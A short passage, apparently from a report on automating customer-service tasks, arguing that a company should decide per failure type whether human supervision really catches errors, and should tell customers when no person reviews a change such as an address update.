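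A company should therefore decide separately for each type of failure whether a supervisor can guard against it. The supervisor is not a safeguard if the failure develops faster than a person can respond, if the supervisor can't get the information needed to recognise it, or if the supervisor detects it less often than required even under good working conditions. The company can then give the task back to people, as it did with number transfers, or let the machine act alone where mistakes are minor and easy to undo, as it did with addresses. If neither is acceptable, it should not automate the task.

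It should also tell customers when nobody reviews a change. A customer who believes a person has checked the new address has less reason to read the text message and undo a mistake.
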